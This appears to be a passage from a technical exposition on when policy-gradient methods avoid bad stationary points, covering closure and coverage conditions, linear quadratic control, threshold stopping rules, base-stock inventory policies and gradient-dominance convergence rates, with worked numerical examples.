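The gain is never negative, because $J_\pi(s)$ is an average of the Q-values of the actions that $\pi$ takes in $s$. Bhandari and Russo call this gain the error in Bellman's equation. The aim is to show that the gain is zero in every state that matters.

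The policy gradient theorem applies by differentiability, so the per-period cost and the one-step objective $\mathcal B(\theta'\mid\theta)$ have the same gradient at $\theta'=\theta$. Stationarity depends only on that gradient and the set of allowed parameters, so $\theta$ is also a stationary point of the one-step objective.

The premise about the one-step objective now says that $\theta$ minimises it over the class. Its value at $\theta'=\theta$ is the average of $J_\pi$, because $Q_\pi(s,\pi)=J_\pi(s)$. Hence

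$$\sum_s\eta_\pi(s)J_\pi(s)=\min_{\theta'}\sum_s\eta_\pi(s)Q_\pi(s,\pi_{\theta'}).$$

The minimum on the right is over policies in the class, which might have to trade one state off against another. Closure removes the trade-off, since some policy in the class attains the minimum in all states at once:

$$\min_{\theta'}\sum_s\eta_\pi(s)Q_\pi(s,\pi_{\theta'})=\sum_s\eta_\pi(s)\min_aQ_\pi(s,a).$$

Combining the two equations gives $\sum_s\eta_\pi(s)G_\pi(s)=0$. No term is negative, so the gain is zero in every state that $\pi$ visits.

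It remains to deal with states that $\pi$ might not visit but an optimal policy $\pi^*$ would. Coverage gives all of these states positive starting probability, so $\pi$ visits them too, if only in the first period. The gain is therefore zero wherever $\pi^*$ goes, and the performance difference lemma finishes the proof:

$$\ell(\pi)-\ell(\pi^*)=\sum_s\eta_{\pi^*}(s)\big[J_\pi(s)-Q_\pi(s,\pi^*)\big]\le\sum_s\eta_{\pi^*}(s)\,G_\pi(s)=0.$$

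The proof reduces the question about the long-run cost, which can have almost any shape, to a one-step problem that is usually much simpler. It does not assume that the per-period cost is convex. It uses closure only at the stationary point, so it still holds if the class lacks an improved policy elsewhere.

Examples show what goes wrong without each of the last three premises. The two-state problem satisfies every premise except closure. Its one-step objective is linear in $\theta$, and runs start in both states. At $\theta=0$, with 40% of runs starting on the right, the one-step objective equals $0.92\times5+0.08\times6=5.08$, the minimum within the class. Choosing the action separately in each state would lower the minimum to $0.92\times5+0.08\times4.8=4.984$. The two sides of the closure step differ by 0.096, the right state's share of time (0.08) multiplied by its one-step gain (1.2).

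In Bhandari and Russo's chain of states, only the coverage condition fails, because every run starts at one end and the gradient contains no information about the states further along. The one-step premise fails in some problems with a single state. In these problems, the one-step objective and the per-period cost differ only by a constant, so any bad local minimum of one is a bad local minimum of the other.

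### All policies in a finite problem

With finitely many states and actions and a separate probability for each pair, closure holds automatically. The one-step objective is

$$\mathcal B(\pi'\mid\pi)=\sum_s\eta_\pi(s)\sum_aQ_\pi(s,a)\,\pi'(a\mid s),$$

which is linear in the new probabilities. A linear function on a convex set has no stationary points except its minima. Differentiability also holds, because the occupancy measure is a smooth function of the probabilities. So with a starting distribution that covers enough states, gradient descent on the probabilities has no bad stationary points, however many states there are and however the costs interact.

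The theorem is less useful for softmax scores. A softmax policy never gives an action zero probability, so in most problems no setting of the scores is optimal and the cost has no stationary points. In those problems the theorem holds only vacuously. Bhandari and Russo fix this by adding a convex penalty to each period's cost. The penalty grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero, and the penalised problem has a minimum at finite scores.

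To show that the penalised problem has no other stationary points, they fix one score in each state, so that each policy corresponds to exactly one set of scores. Any small change in the probabilities then corresponds to a small change in the scores, so if the probabilities have a downhill direction, the scores do too. By the theorem, the probabilities have a downhill direction at every policy that is not optimal for the penalised problem. This guarantee is stronger than the one the entropy bonus gives in the two-state problem, where the policy class is not closed and a moderate bonus leaves the bad local minimum in place.

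### Linear policies in linear quadratic control

Complete classes grow with the number of states, so the more interesting cases are small classes that are closed because they suit the problem. The classic one comes from control engineering. The state $s$ is a vector of deviations from a target, the action $a$ is a vector of corrections, and both can take any real values. The state moves according to $s_{t+1}=As_t+Ba_t$, and each period costs

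$$g(s,a)=a^\top Ra+s^\top Cs,$$

where $R$ and $C$ are positive definite matrices, which means that any nonzero deviation or correction has a positive cost. The policy class consists of the linear rules $a=\theta s$, where $\theta$ is a matrix.

The cost-to-go of a linear policy is a quadratic function, $J_\theta(s)=s^\top K_\theta s$. Its Q-function is therefore

$$Q_\theta(s,a)=a^\top Ra+s^\top Cs+\gamma\,(As+Ba)^\top K_\theta\,(As+Ba).$$

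For a fixed state this is a convex quadratic in $a$. Setting its derivative to zero gives the best one-step action, $a=\theta^+s$, where the matrix $\theta^+$ is the only solution of

$$(R+\gamma B^\top K_\theta B)\,\theta^++\gamma B^\top K_\theta A=0.$$

The matrix $\theta^+$ does not depend on $s$, so the improved policy is again linear and the class is closed. Control theorists have known since the work of Kleinman and Hewer around 1970 that repeating this update from any stable linear policy leads to the optimal one.

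A case with one dimension makes the formula concrete. Let $s_{t+1}=s_t+a_t$, let each period cost $s^2+a^2$, and let $\gamma=0.8$. The policy $a=-ks$ removes a fraction $k$ of the deviation in each period. From $s=1$ its total cost is

$$K=\frac{1+k^2}{1-0.8(1-k)^2},\qquad\text{and the update is}\qquad k^+=\frac{0.8K}{1+0.8K}.$$

Starting from a policy that does nothing, policy iteration gives:

| Iteration | Fraction removed, $k$ | Total cost from $s=1$ |
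|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.000 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 1.694 |
| 2 | 0.575 | 1.555 |
| 3 | 0.554 | 1.554 |

The first update overshoots because it is calculated as if no corrections will follow, which makes it worth removing most of the deviation now. When the plan includes later corrections, a smaller correction now is better.

The slope of the total cost with respect to $k$ shows how gradient descent relates to this sequence:

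$$\frac{dK}{dk}=2\,(1+0.8K)\,(k-k^+)\sum_{t=0}^\infty0.8^t s_t^2.$$

Every factor except $k-k^+$ is positive, so the downhill direction always points from the current policy towards its policy-iteration update. The slope is zero only when the update leaves the policy unchanged. At $k=0$ the slope is $2\times5\times(-0.8)\times5=-40$.

The general theorem assumes bounded costs, so it does not directly apply to linear quadratic control, where costs have no upper limit and some linear policies make the state grow so fast that the total cost is infinite. Bhandari and Russo therefore prove the result separately, using the same ideas. They move the policy a short way from $\theta$ towards $\theta^+$, use the convexity of the Q-function to show that no state's cost-to-go rises, and conclude that the average cost falls at a positive rate unless $\theta$ is already optimal.

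Coverage is much easier to satisfy here than in a finite problem. The one-step gain of a linear policy is a nonnegative quadratic function of the state, $G_\theta(s)=s^\top Ms$. In an $n$-dimensional problem, such a function is zero everywhere if it is zero at $n$ linearly independent states. So it is enough for runs to start from $n$ such states, even though the state space is infinite. In the one-dimensional example, any nonzero starting state is enough.

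### The direct calculation by Fazel and colleagues

Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, had already proved that gradient descent finds the optimal linear policy, and their work prompted Bhandari and Russo's. They study the undiscounted problem and differentiate the cost directly. With discounting added and in the notation used here, their formula for the gradient of the total cost becomes

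$$2\,(R+\gamma B^\top K_\theta B)\,(\theta-\theta^+)\,\Sigma_\theta,\qquad\Sigma_\theta=\mathbb E\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^ts_ts_t^\top.$$

This is the matrix version of the one-dimensional slope. The first matrix is invertible, so if $\Sigma_\theta$ is also invertible, the gradient is zero only when $\theta=\theta^+$. Fazel and colleagues' version of the result is that at a stationary point, either the policy is optimal or $\Sigma_\theta$ lacks full rank. A starting distribution that spans all directions rules out the second case.

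They also show why a proof by convexity could not work. For states with three or more dimensions, they construct a problem in which two linear policies have finite cost but their average has infinite cost. The one-step objective remains a convex quadratic.

That construction conflicts with one detail in Bhandari and Russo's account. They define a policy as stable if the matrix $A+B\theta$ has norm below $1/\sqrt\gamma$, and say that all other linear policies have infinite cost. Policies that satisfy the norm condition form a convex set, so an average of two of them would always be stable. In fact, the cost is finite whenever the eigenvalues of $A+B\theta$ are smaller than $1/\sqrt\gamma$ in absolute value. A matrix with a large norm can satisfy this condition, for example if it sends every state to zero within two periods. Their argument about stationary points still works if the eigenvalue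 condition replaces the norm condition.

For this problem, the direct calculation gives more than Theorem 1 does, because Fazel and colleagues also obtain convergence rates, including for gradients estimated from simulated runs. But their calculation depends on closed-form expressions that few other problems have. The closure argument requires only the form of the improved policy, so it also applies to problems very different from linear control.

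### Threshold rules in optimal stopping

One such problem is selling an asset. In each period the seller observes some context $x$, such as the state of the economy, and receives an offer $y$. Accepting ends the process, while rejecting has no penalty except the delay. The context changes at random and the seller cannot influence it. Each offer comes from a distribution with density $q_x$ that depends only on the current context. We count a sale at price $y$ as a cost of $-y$ to keep the objective in terms of costs.

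Each policy in the class has one threshold $\theta_x$ for each context $x$, and the seller accepts an offer $y$ if $y\ge\theta_x$. Let $c_\pi(x)$ be the expected discounted proceeds from rejecting the current offer and following $\pi$ afterwards. It does not depend on $y$, because a rejected offer has no effect on later ones. The best one-step decision is to accept if $y\ge c_\pi(x)$, which is the threshold rule with $\theta_x=c_\pi(x)$, so the class is closed under policy improvement.

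Suppose there is a single context, offers are uniform between 100 and 200, and $\gamma=0.9$. A seller who accepts everything expects 150. Waiting one period is worth $0.9\times150=135$, so the improved threshold is 135. The next two updates raise the threshold to 143.0 and then 143.5, where it settles, and the expected proceeds rise to 159.5.

The slope of the one-step objective with respect to a new threshold $\theta'_x$ is

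$$w(x)\,q_x(\theta'_x)\,\big(\theta'_x-c_\pi(x)\big),$$

where $w(x)$ is the discounted share of time that the seller spends in context $x$ before selling. If the density is positive over the whole range of possible offers, the slope is negative below $c_\pi(x)$ and positive above it. The only stationary point is then the best threshold, or the lowest possible offer if $c_\pi(x)$ is lower still. The objective need not be convex, since the density can make its slope steeper in some places than in others.

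The condition on the density matters. Suppose half the offers are uniform between 100 and 110, the other half are uniform between 190 and 200, and $\gamma=0.5$. A seller with a threshold of 150 accepts only the high offers and expects 130, while accepting every offer would bring an expected 150. But no offer falls near the threshold, so changing it slightly has no effect and the slope is zero. The threshold of 150 is therefore a bad stationary point of both the one-step objective and the true cost, even though the class is still closed and the starting distribution can cover everything.

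Threshold rules also show that a closed class need not be convex, meaning that it need not contain every mixture of two of its policies. An equal mixture of the thresholds 120 and 160 accepts an offer of 140 half the time, which no single threshold does. The general theorem in the first version of Bhandari and Russo's paper, from June 2019, required a convex class, so it did not cover threshold rules. In the proof, Bhandari and Russo moved the policy along the straight line from $\pi$ to $\pi^+$ and showed that the per-period cost falls at a rate of at least $\sum_s\eta_\pi(s)G_\pi(s)$. For the cyclist who never pumps and starts with a firm tyre, this bound is $\tfrac12\times2=1$, which equals the slope found earlier.

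With threshold rules, that straight line leaves the class. The 2019 version therefore treated optimal stopping separately, using a different downhill direction and a smoothed class in which the probability of acceptance rises gradually with the offer. The smoothing also allowed for discrete offers, which would make the cost jump as a sharp threshold moved. The version that Bhandari and Russo published in *Operations Research* in 2024 drops the convexity requirement and requires only that the one-step objective have no suboptimal stationary points. The general theorem then covers sharp thresholds, provided that offers have a suitable density.

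### How often closure holds

These examples come from dynamic programming textbooks, and researchers had worked out the form of their optimal policies long before anyone applied policy gradients to them. Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025), in *Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Beyond Compatible Function Approximation*, consider closure improbable in problems without special structure unless the policy class is already close to complete. They add in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that researchers generally regard closure and coverage as too strong to hold in practice, and that it is hard to measure how far they hold.

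If a programmer chooses a policy class before knowing the problem, the class is guaranteed to be closed under policy improvement only if it contains every deterministic policy. To see why, pick any deterministic policy $d$ and consider a problem in which actions have no effect on later states, following $d$ carries no penalty, and any other action carries a penalty of 1. The unique improved policy is $d$, whatever the current policy, so the class must contain $d$. Since $d$ was arbitrary, the class must contain every deterministic policy. With twenty yes-or-no readings and two actions, there are 2 to the power of about a million of these.

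So closure depends on how the class matches the problem, not on its small size alone. At the other extreme, a class containing only an optimal policy is closed, but we can't specify it without already having solved the problem. Linear control and optimal stopping lie in between. In both, we can prove from the form of the costs and dynamics that improved policies have a certain shape, without knowing which policy of that shape is best.

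Merged states are a harder case. DeWeese and Qu object that closure assumptions rule them out, along with the multi-agent problems described earlier. The clear exception is when each action has the same cost and the same probability of leading to each group from every state in a group. A policy that treats those states alike then has the same Q-function in all of them, so an improved policy can also treat them alike, and the class is closed. But such states are effectively identical, and programmers usually merge states that are merely similar or that the agent cannot tell apart. There is then no reason to expect the same action to be best in all of them.

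The objection limits where the theorem applies, but it does not follow that gradient descent fails everywhere else. Bhandari and Russo write that some condition of this kind "appears to be necessary", citing the two-state problem. That problem shows that realisability is not enough. It does not show that closure is needed, and a small change to the costs gives a counterexample. Raise the cost of staying left from 1 to 1.95, and keep $\gamma=0.8$ and the same starting distribution. For the always-left policy, going right once from the left state still raises the cost, by 0.09, while staying right when already there lowers it by 1.96. The improved policy is outside the class, just as before. But the slope at $\theta=0$ is now

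$$0.92\times0.09-0.08\times1.96\approx-0.07,$$

and the cost falls all the way to $\theta=1$, the best of all policies. The class is realisable and not closed, and it has no trap.

Sherman and colleagues give an example in which the class is not even realisable. From a central state, action $u$ leads to one side state and action $b$ to another, and every action in a side state leads back to the centre. The only costs come from repeating an action: choosing $u$ in the state that $u$ led to, or $b$ in the state that $b$ led to, costs 1. The policy must use the same probability $\alpha$ of choosing $u$ in every state. From the centre, its total cost is

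$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\big(\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2\big).$$

This function is convex, and gradient descent finds its minimum at $\alpha=1/2$. With $\gamma=0.8$ the minimum is 1.11, while a policy that could distinguish the states would have zero cost. In both this problem and the original two-state one, costs depend on two successive draws from the same distribution. The curve opens upwards here because equal draws have a high cost, and downwards in the two-state problem because unequal draws do. Closure fails in both problems, so it cannot be used to distinguish them.

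*The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, for general policy classes that are not closed, no algorithm can reliably find a nearly best-in-class policy from a reasonable number of simulated runs, even if it can restart them from a well-spread distribution. The proof relies on a class that is not realisable, meaning that it contains no optimal policy. The paper has no such impossibility result for realisable classes, but it shows that realisability alone is not enough for conservative policy iteration, a classical algorithm that mixes each improved policy with the current one. A different algorithm could therefore still work for all classes like the one in the two-state problem, which contain an optimal policy but not the improvements that lead to it.

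## Separate parameters for each period

When a problem ends after a fixed number of periods, the policy class can satisfy realisability instead of the stronger condition of closure. Bhandari and Russo prove this in Theorem 3 for policies with separate parameters for each period, provided that some conditions on coverage and the one-step objective hold.

### The premises of Theorem 3

Suppose costs stop after $H$ periods. Each state records the period as well as the situation, for example "three units in stock, two periods left", so the problem is a special case of the infinite-horizon model. The examples below leave out discounting, which makes no difference to the argument. Besides differentiability, the theorem has four premises:

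- *Separate parameters.* The parameters split into blocks $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_H$ that can vary independently, and $\theta_h$ affects only the actions in period $h$.
- *Realisability.* The class contains an optimal policy.
- *A well-behaved one-step objective.* Take the one-step objective with the optimal cost-to-go in place of the current policy's. Whichever policy in the class supplies the state weights, each stationary point of this objective is a global minimum.
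- *Coverage.* Every state that any policy in the class visits has positive probability under the starting distribution.

The conclusion is that every stationary point of the per-period cost is an optimal policy.

The premise about the one-step objective is weaker than its counterpart in Theorem 1, which concerns the cost-to-go of every policy in the class. The coverage premise is stronger, since Theorem 1 requires coverage only of the states that an optimal policy visits. Here, some runs must start late, with fewer than $H$ periods left. Bhandari and Russo note that a simulator typically allows this.

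### Backward induction

Let $\theta$ be a stationary point with policy $\pi$, and let $S_h$ be the set of states in period $h$. By the policy gradient theorem, $\theta$ is also a stationary point of the one-step objective. Because the blocks vary independently, each $\theta_h$ must be a stationary point of its own part,

$$\mathcal B_h(\theta_h'\mid\theta)=\sum_{s\in S_h}\eta_\pi(s)\,Q_\pi(s,\pi_{\theta_h'}).$$

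The proof starts with the last period. No costs follow it, so $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is just the immediate cost $g(s,a)$, whatever the policy. It therefore equals the optimal Q-function $Q^*(s,a)$, and the premise about the one-step objective makes $\theta_H$ a global minimum of $\mathcal B_H$. By realisability, some setting of $\theta_H$ is optimal in every last-period state at once, so the minimum is the weighted average of the optimal cost-to-go $J^*$. Hence

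$$\sum_{s\in S_H}\eta_\pi(s)\,\big[J_\pi(s)-J^*(s)\big]=0.$$

No term is negative, so $J_\pi=J^*$ in every last-period state with positive weight. By coverage, these states include every last-period state that some policy in the class can reach.

In period $H-1$, the Q-function is the immediate cost plus the expected cost-to-go in period $H$, which is now known to be optimal. So $Q_\pi=Q^*$ here too, and the same argument shows that $\pi$ is optimal from period $H-1$ onwards. Repeating it period by period reaches the first. (One line of Bhandari and Russo's proof treats $J_\pi-J^*$ as never positive, when in fact it is never negative. Reversing the inequality signs repairs it.)

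Closure is unnecessary here because the induction works backward through the periods. When it reaches period $h$, later behaviour is already optimal, so the only one-step improvement the class must contain is the optimal policy's choice. Theorem 1 must allow for a stationary point with any future behaviour, so it requires the class to contain an improved policy for each policy in it.

A two-period example shows why coverage must extend to states that the current policy avoids. In the first period, the decision-maker either pays 1 to finish or enters a room for free. In the room, one action costs nothing and the other costs 5. Let $p$ be the probability of entering and $q$ the probability of the expensive action. If every run starts in the first period, the expected cost is

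$$1+p\,(5q-1).$$

At $p=0$, $q=1$ the cost is 1, and no small change lowers it. Entering more often would raise the cost because the policy chooses badly in the room, and changing $q$ has no effect because no run reaches the room. The optimum, $p=1$ and $q=0$, has cost 0. If some runs start in the room, gradient updates lower $q$, and entering lowers the cost once $q$ falls below 0.2.

### Base-stock levels in inventory control

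Bhandari and Russo apply their analysis to a shop that orders stock before each period's random demand. Each unit costs $c$ to order, each unit left over costs $b$ to hold for a period, and each unit of unmet demand costs $p$. Unmet demand carries over as negative stock. A *base-stock policy* sets a target level $\theta_h$ for each period. The shop orders up to the target if stock is below it and orders nothing otherwise. Inventory theorists have long known that some base-stock policy is optimal, so the class is realisable.

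In the last period, raising the stock after ordering by a small unit costs $c$, adds $b$ if the unit is left over, and saves $p$ if a customer wants it. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of demand, the best level balances these effects:

$$c+b\,F(\theta)=p\,\big(1-F(\theta)\big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad F(\theta)=\frac{p-c}{p+b}.$$

With $c=1$, $b=1$, $p=3$ and demand uniform on $[0,1]$, the last-period level is 0.5.

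Now add one earlier period. Leftover stock there has an extra benefit, because it reduces the next order. If each leftover unit saved the full ordering cost of 1, that saving would cancel the cost of ordering it earlier, and the best level would satisfy $F(\theta)=p/(p+b)=0.75$. But when demand is very low, the leftover stock exceeds 0.5, more than the shop wants in the last period, and the excess is worth less than 1 per unit. Including this effect gives the condition

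$$2\theta_1^2+2\theta_1-2.5=0,$$

so the first-period level is about 0.725. Starting with no stock, the two levels together cost 1.88, compared with 2.00 for a level of 0.5 in both periods.

The best first level depends on the second, but the best second level is 0.5 whatever the first:

| Second-period level | Best first-period level for it | Expected cost over both periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.823 | 2.08 |
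| 0.25 | 0.750 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.725 | 1.88 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 2.38 |

Gradient descent changes both levels at once instead of working backwards like the proof, and the first may overshoot while the second is still wrong. The induction only guarantees that gradient descent cannot stop at a wrong pair of levels.

The cost is not convex in the levels. If runs start empty and the first level is 0.9, the slope with respect to the second level is $-0.20$ at 0, $-0.36$ at 0.2 and zero at 0.5. The slope varies this way because it is the product of the probability that stock is below the level and the slope of a convex function for the cost of having a given amount in stock. The convex function's slope changes sign only at the best level. The probability affects only the steepness, unless it is zero, in which case changing the level has no effect. Bhandari and Russo rule out a zero probability by letting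 runs start in any period and with any feasible amount of stock.

Kunnumkal and Topaloglu had already proved in 2008 that a stochastic approximation method finds the optimal base-stock levels, even though the cost is not convex. Bhandari and Russo describe that proof as intricate and derive the absence of bad stationary points from their general theorem. However, Chen, Hu and Zhao (2024) point out in *Landscape of Policy Optimization for Finite Horizon MDPs* that Kunnumkal and Topaloglu used biased gradients to minimise the cost-to-go functions, whereas standard policy gradient minimises the total cost directly.

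Inventory control does not always need separate levels. If the shop could settle its final stock at the ordering price, receiving 1 for each leftover unit and paying 1 for each missing one, the best level would be 0.75 in every period. *Information Limits of Multistage Inventory Control* (2026) studies the case where demand has the same distribution throughout and one level is best in all periods. From a low initial stock, using the level $s$ for $T$ periods costs $T\,g(s)$, where $g$ is convex, so every local minimum over a single shared level is global. Sharing also saves data, because pooling the demand observations from all periods reduces the paper's upper bound on the data needed from cubic to quadratic in the number of periods.

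### Why the two-state trap remains

Suppose the two-state problem lasts ten periods, and the policy goes right with probability $\theta_h$ in period $h$, in both states. This class has ten parameters instead of one, but it is not realisable. In the last period, going left is best in the left state (1 against 2) and going right is best in the right state (0 against 2), so no single $\theta_{10}$ is optimal in both. Going right is optimal in both states in every earlier period, but the proof still fails because its induction has to start in the last period.

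The trap is still there too. From the second period on, the expected cost of period $h$ is

$$1+\theta_{h-1}+\theta_h-3\,\theta_{h-1}\theta_h.$$

If 40% of runs start on the right, the slopes at the always-left policy are 0.8 for $\theta_1$, 2 for each of $\theta_2$ to $\theta_9$, and 1 for $\theta_{10}$. All are positive, so always going left is a local minimum. Its cost is 10.4, compared with 1.2 for always going right. These figures are for runs that start in the first period, but the slopes stay positive if runs are equally likely to start in any of the ten periods.

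A change to the ending removes the trap. Suppose the decision-maker pays an extra 2 for finishing in the left state. Going right is now optimal in both states in every period, so the class is realisable. The slope for the last parameter becomes

$$1-3\theta_9-2=-1-3\theta_9,$$

which is always negative, so every stationary point has $\theta_{10}=1$. Given that, the slope for $\theta_9$ is $-1-3\theta_8$, also always negative, and so on back to the first period. The only stationary point is the optimal policy. Yet the class is not closed under policy improvement: if the policy always goes left, the best one-step choice in period 9 is left in the left state and right in the right state. Theorem 1 therefore does not apply to this class, but Theorem 3 does.

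Separate parameters are essential here. If all ten periods share a single $\theta$ and the extra charge is the same, the slope at $\theta=0$ is $+15.8$, so always going left is still a local minimum. The charge favors going right only at the end, and a shared parameter cannot change the policy in the last period alone.

### Convergence rates

Theorem 3 identifies the stationary points but gives no convergence rate for gradient descent, a question Bhandari and Russo left open. *Beyond Stationarity* (2023) proves that, for softmax policies over a finite horizon, exact gradient updates come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ steps.

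Chen and colleagues obtain faster rates, including for restricted classes with continuous states and actions. They show that the total cost $\ell$ satisfies the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz condition, a form of gradient dominance:

$$\ell(\theta)-\min\ell\;\le\;\frac{1}{2\mu}\,d(\theta)^2,$$

where $d(\theta)$ is the steepest rate at which the cost falls in any feasible direction, and $\mu$ is a positive constant. (In the version for the NeurIPS 2025 conference, Chen and colleagues call it the Polyak–Łojasiewicz–Kurdyka condition.) At a stationary point $d(\theta)=0$, so the excess cost is zero.

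Their theorem has three conditions:

- The one-step objective for each period has gradients no larger than a constant $G$.
- The one-step objective built on the best policy's Q-function satisfies the same inequality in each period, with a constant $\mu_Q$.
- A wrong choice in a later period $k$ changes the gradient for an earlier period by at most $M$ times the extra cost of that choice. Both are measured with the current policy before period $k$ and the best policy after it.

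Over $T$ periods, the total cost then satisfies the inequality with

$$\mu=\frac{\mu_Q^3}{e\,M^2G^2T^2}.$$

The third and least familiar condition is what Chen and colleagues call a sequential decomposition inequality. In the inventory example, with the first level held at 0.725, a second level of 0 shifts the slope for the first level by 0.5 and adds 0.22 to the cost. A second level of 0.4 shifts the slope by only 0.02 and adds 0.014. Both the shift and the added cost shrink roughly with the square of the error in the second level. Smoothness alone would only guarantee that the shift is at most proportional to the error, and with that weaker bound Chen and colleagues' analysis gives a constant that worsens exponentially with the number of periods.

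The condition also excludes the room example, even though all runs in this theorem start in the first period. When no run enters the room, choosing the expensive action there does not affect the cost but shifts the slope for entering by 5, so no finite $M$ can satisfy the inequality.

With exact gradients and a step size of $1/L$, where $L$ is the smoothness constant, each projected step removes at least a fraction $\mu/(4L+\mu)$ of the remaining excess cost. The number of steps needed to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$ therefore grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$. If each gradient is instead an average over $N$ simulated samples with variance $\sigma^2$, the excess cost shrinks similarly, down to a floor of $17\sigma^2/(\mu N)$. Reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ with these sampled gradients takes about $1/\varepsilon$ samples in total, up to logarithmic factors.

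Chen and colleagues apply the theorem to four kinds of problem:

| Problem | Policy class |
|---|---|
| Finite states and actions, with an entropy penalty | all randomised policies |
| Linear quadratic control | affine rules (linear plus a constant) |
| Inventory whose demand depends on a changing market state | a base-stock level for each market state and period |
| Cash management, where a firm can add or withdraw cash | a lower and an upper target for each period |

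In all four, the bounds grow polynomially with the number of periods. For the inventory and cash problems, these were the first bounds on the number of samples needed. In 2014, Huh and Rusmevichientong analyzed biased gradient methods and obtained bounds for related problems, but those bounds grow exponentially with the number of periods.

The third condition comes close to requiring realisability, which is not itself one of the three conditions. Because the extra cost in the third condition can never be negative, the best-in-class policy's rule in every period after the first must be at least as good as any other rule in the class, for every distribution of states that the class can produce. The ten-period version of the two-state problem without the final charge does not meet this requirement. The best-in-class policy goes right in the last period, but going left has a cost 1 lower if the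 earlier parameters have taken the decision-maker to the left state.

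## Gradient dominance and the starting distribution

Theorem 1 identifies the points where gradient descent can stop, but it does not bound how long the descent takes. For finite-horizon problems, Chen, Hu and Zhao obtained such bounds from an inequality relating the excess cost to the slope. Bhandari and Russo use a more general version of that inequality for infinite-horizon problems. Its constant depends on the starting distribution, so one can calculate how much poor coverage slows the descent.

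### Definition and convergence rates

Let $f$ be a differentiable function on a closed convex set $X$. It is *$(c,\mu)$-gradient dominated*, for constants $c>0$ and $\mu\ge0$, if every $x$ in $X$ satisfies

$$f(x)-\min_X f\;\le\;\max_{x'\in X}\Big[c\,\langle\nabla f(x),\,x-x'\rangle-\frac{\mu}{2}\|x-x'\|^2\Big].$$

The left side is the excess cost of $x$. When $\mu=0$, the right side is $c$ times the largest first-order reduction in cost from any move within $X$. Bhandari and Russo call this case gradient dominance of degree one, and the case $\mu>0$ degree two. At a stationary point, no feasible direction lowers the cost to first order, so the right side is zero. The excess cost is then also zero, so the point is a global minimum.

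Every convex function is gradient dominated with $c=1$ and $\mu=0$, because it lies above its tangents. But some functions that are far from convex also qualify. One is the cost in the modified two-state problem where staying left costs 1.95 instead of 1. With $\gamma=0.8$ and 40% of runs starting on the right, it is

$$\ell(\theta)=1.954-0.074\,\theta-1.64\,\theta^2.$$

This curve opens downwards, but it falls all the way from $\theta=0$ to $\theta=1$. At $\theta=0$ the excess cost is 1.714 and the largest reduction predicted from the slope is 0.074, so $c$ must be at least 23.2. That value also works for every other $\theta$. In the original problem no $c$ is large enough, because at $\theta=0$ the excess cost is 0.84 and the predicted reduction is zero.

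Gradient dominance gives convergence rates because it guarantees a steep slope wherever the cost is still high. Write $\delta$ for the current excess cost, and suppose that $X$ has diameter $R$ and the step size $\alpha$ is small enough. In the degree-one case, some point $x'$ has a predicted reduction of at least $\delta/c$. Moving a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards it lowers the cost by at least $\lambda\delta/c-\lambda^2R^2/(2\alpha)$, where the second term allows for curvature. A projected gradient step does at least as well as the best such move, so it lowers the cost by at least

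$$\frac{\alpha\,\delta^2}{2c^2R^2}.$$

The total reduction over $T$ steps cannot exceed the initial excess cost $\delta_0$. It follows that

$$\delta_T\le cR\sqrt{\frac{2\delta_0}{\alpha T}},$$

which is the order $1/\sqrt T$ in Bhandari and Russo's lemma. (They print $c$ under the root, where this derivation gives $c^2$.) The same inequality in fact yields a faster rate. Each step raises $1/\delta$ by at least $\alpha/(2c^2R^2)$, so the excess cost after $T$ steps is at most $2c^2R^2/(\alpha T)$.

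For degree two, Bhandari and Russo consider problems without constraints. The maximum on the right side of the definition is then $c^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2/(2\mu)$. A step of size $1/L$, where $L$ is the smoothness constant, lowers the cost by at least $\|\nabla f(x)\|^2/(2L)$. Together these give

$$\delta_T\le\Big(1-\frac{\mu}{c^2L}\Big)^T\delta_0.$$

The excess cost shrinks geometrically, so each further digit of accuracy takes the same number of steps.

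### Theorem 2 and its proof

Theorem 2 keeps the premises of differentiability and closure from Theorem 1. In place of the premise about stationary points, it assumes that the one-step objective is $(c,\mu)$-gradient dominated for every policy in the class. The conclusion is that the per-period cost is gradient dominated too, with the constants

$$\frac{\kappa}{1-\gamma}\,c\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\kappa}{1-\gamma}\,\mu.$$

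Here $\kappa$ is the *mismatch coefficient*, which Bhandari and Russo call the effective concentrability coefficient. It is the smallest number for which every policy $\pi$ in the class satisfies

$$\sum_s\rho(s)\big[J_\pi(s)-J^*(s)\big]\le\frac{\kappa}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\rho(s)\,G_\pi(s),$$

where $J^*$ is the optimal cost-to-go and $G_\pi(s)$ is the one-step gain from the proof of Theorem 1. If $\kappa$ is large, a policy can be far from optimal even though no single change of action in the starting states would help much.

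The proof begins with two inequalities:

$$\ell(\pi)-\ell(\pi^*)=(1-\gamma)\sum_s\rho(s)\big[J_\pi(s)-J^*(s)\big]\le\kappa\sum_s\rho(s)G_\pi(s)\le\frac{\kappa}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\eta_\pi(s)G_\pi(s).$$

The first applies the definition of $\kappa$. The second holds because a policy spends at least a share $(1-\gamma)\rho(s)$ of its discounted time in state $s$. By closure, some policy in the class achieves the gain in every state at once, so the last sum equals the one-step objective at the current parameters minus its minimum over the class:

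$$\sum_s\eta_\pi(s)G_\pi(s)=\mathcal B(\theta\mid\theta)-\min_{\theta'}\mathcal B(\theta'\mid\theta).$$

Gradient dominance of the one-step objective bounds this difference in terms of its gradient at $\theta'=\theta$. By the policy gradient theorem that gradient is $\nabla\ell(\theta)$, so

$$\ell(\pi)-\ell(\pi^*)\le\frac{\kappa}{1-\gamma}\max_{\theta'}\Big[c\,\langle\nabla\ell(\theta),\theta-\theta'\rangle-\frac\mu2\|\theta-\theta'\|^2\Big].$$

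The printed statement of Theorem 2 inverts the factor to $(1-\gamma)/\kappa$, which would mean that worse coverage speeds up learning. The published proof gives the factor shown here.

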